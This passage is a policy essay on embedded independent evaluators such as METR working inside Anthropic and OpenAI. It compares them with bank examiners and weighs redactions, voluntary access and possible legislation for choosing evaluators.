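Amodei's third principle is one attempt to make oversight depend less on trusting companies or politicians. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

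This kind of access lets evaluators check claims that outsiders otherwise couldn't, such as how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving. Irwin and colleagues report that METR estimated in November that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own development. METR could hardly have measured this without Anthropic's cooperation, and the finding is unlikely to reassure the public.

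Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the evaluators have less authority. The law gives bank examiners their access, so a bank can't make them leave, and regulators can order the bank to change what it does. METR has access because Anthropic invited it, and it can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. However, METR can tell the public more, because bank examiners' reports are usually confidential.

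Redactions are an obvious target for sceptics. A reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing, and someone who already distrusts the company will assume the second. Evaluators could reduce this suspicion by stating how many passages the company removed and whether they agreed with each removal. An independent referee could rule on any removals they disputed.

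Voluntary access may also prove fragile, because narrow promises are the safest from a company lawyer's perspective. The law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

A law could take control of access away from the companies, as Amodei proposes, but someone would have to decide who qualifies as an evaluator. If a federal agency chose them, a new president could replace them, and the other party might stop believing their reports. A fixed term that outlasts a presidency, or approval by members of both parties, would make that harder. Neither would help much with the many voters who have never heard of METR. They will probably learn about its findings from a politician, a news outlet or an AI assistant, and judge them by how much they trust that source.
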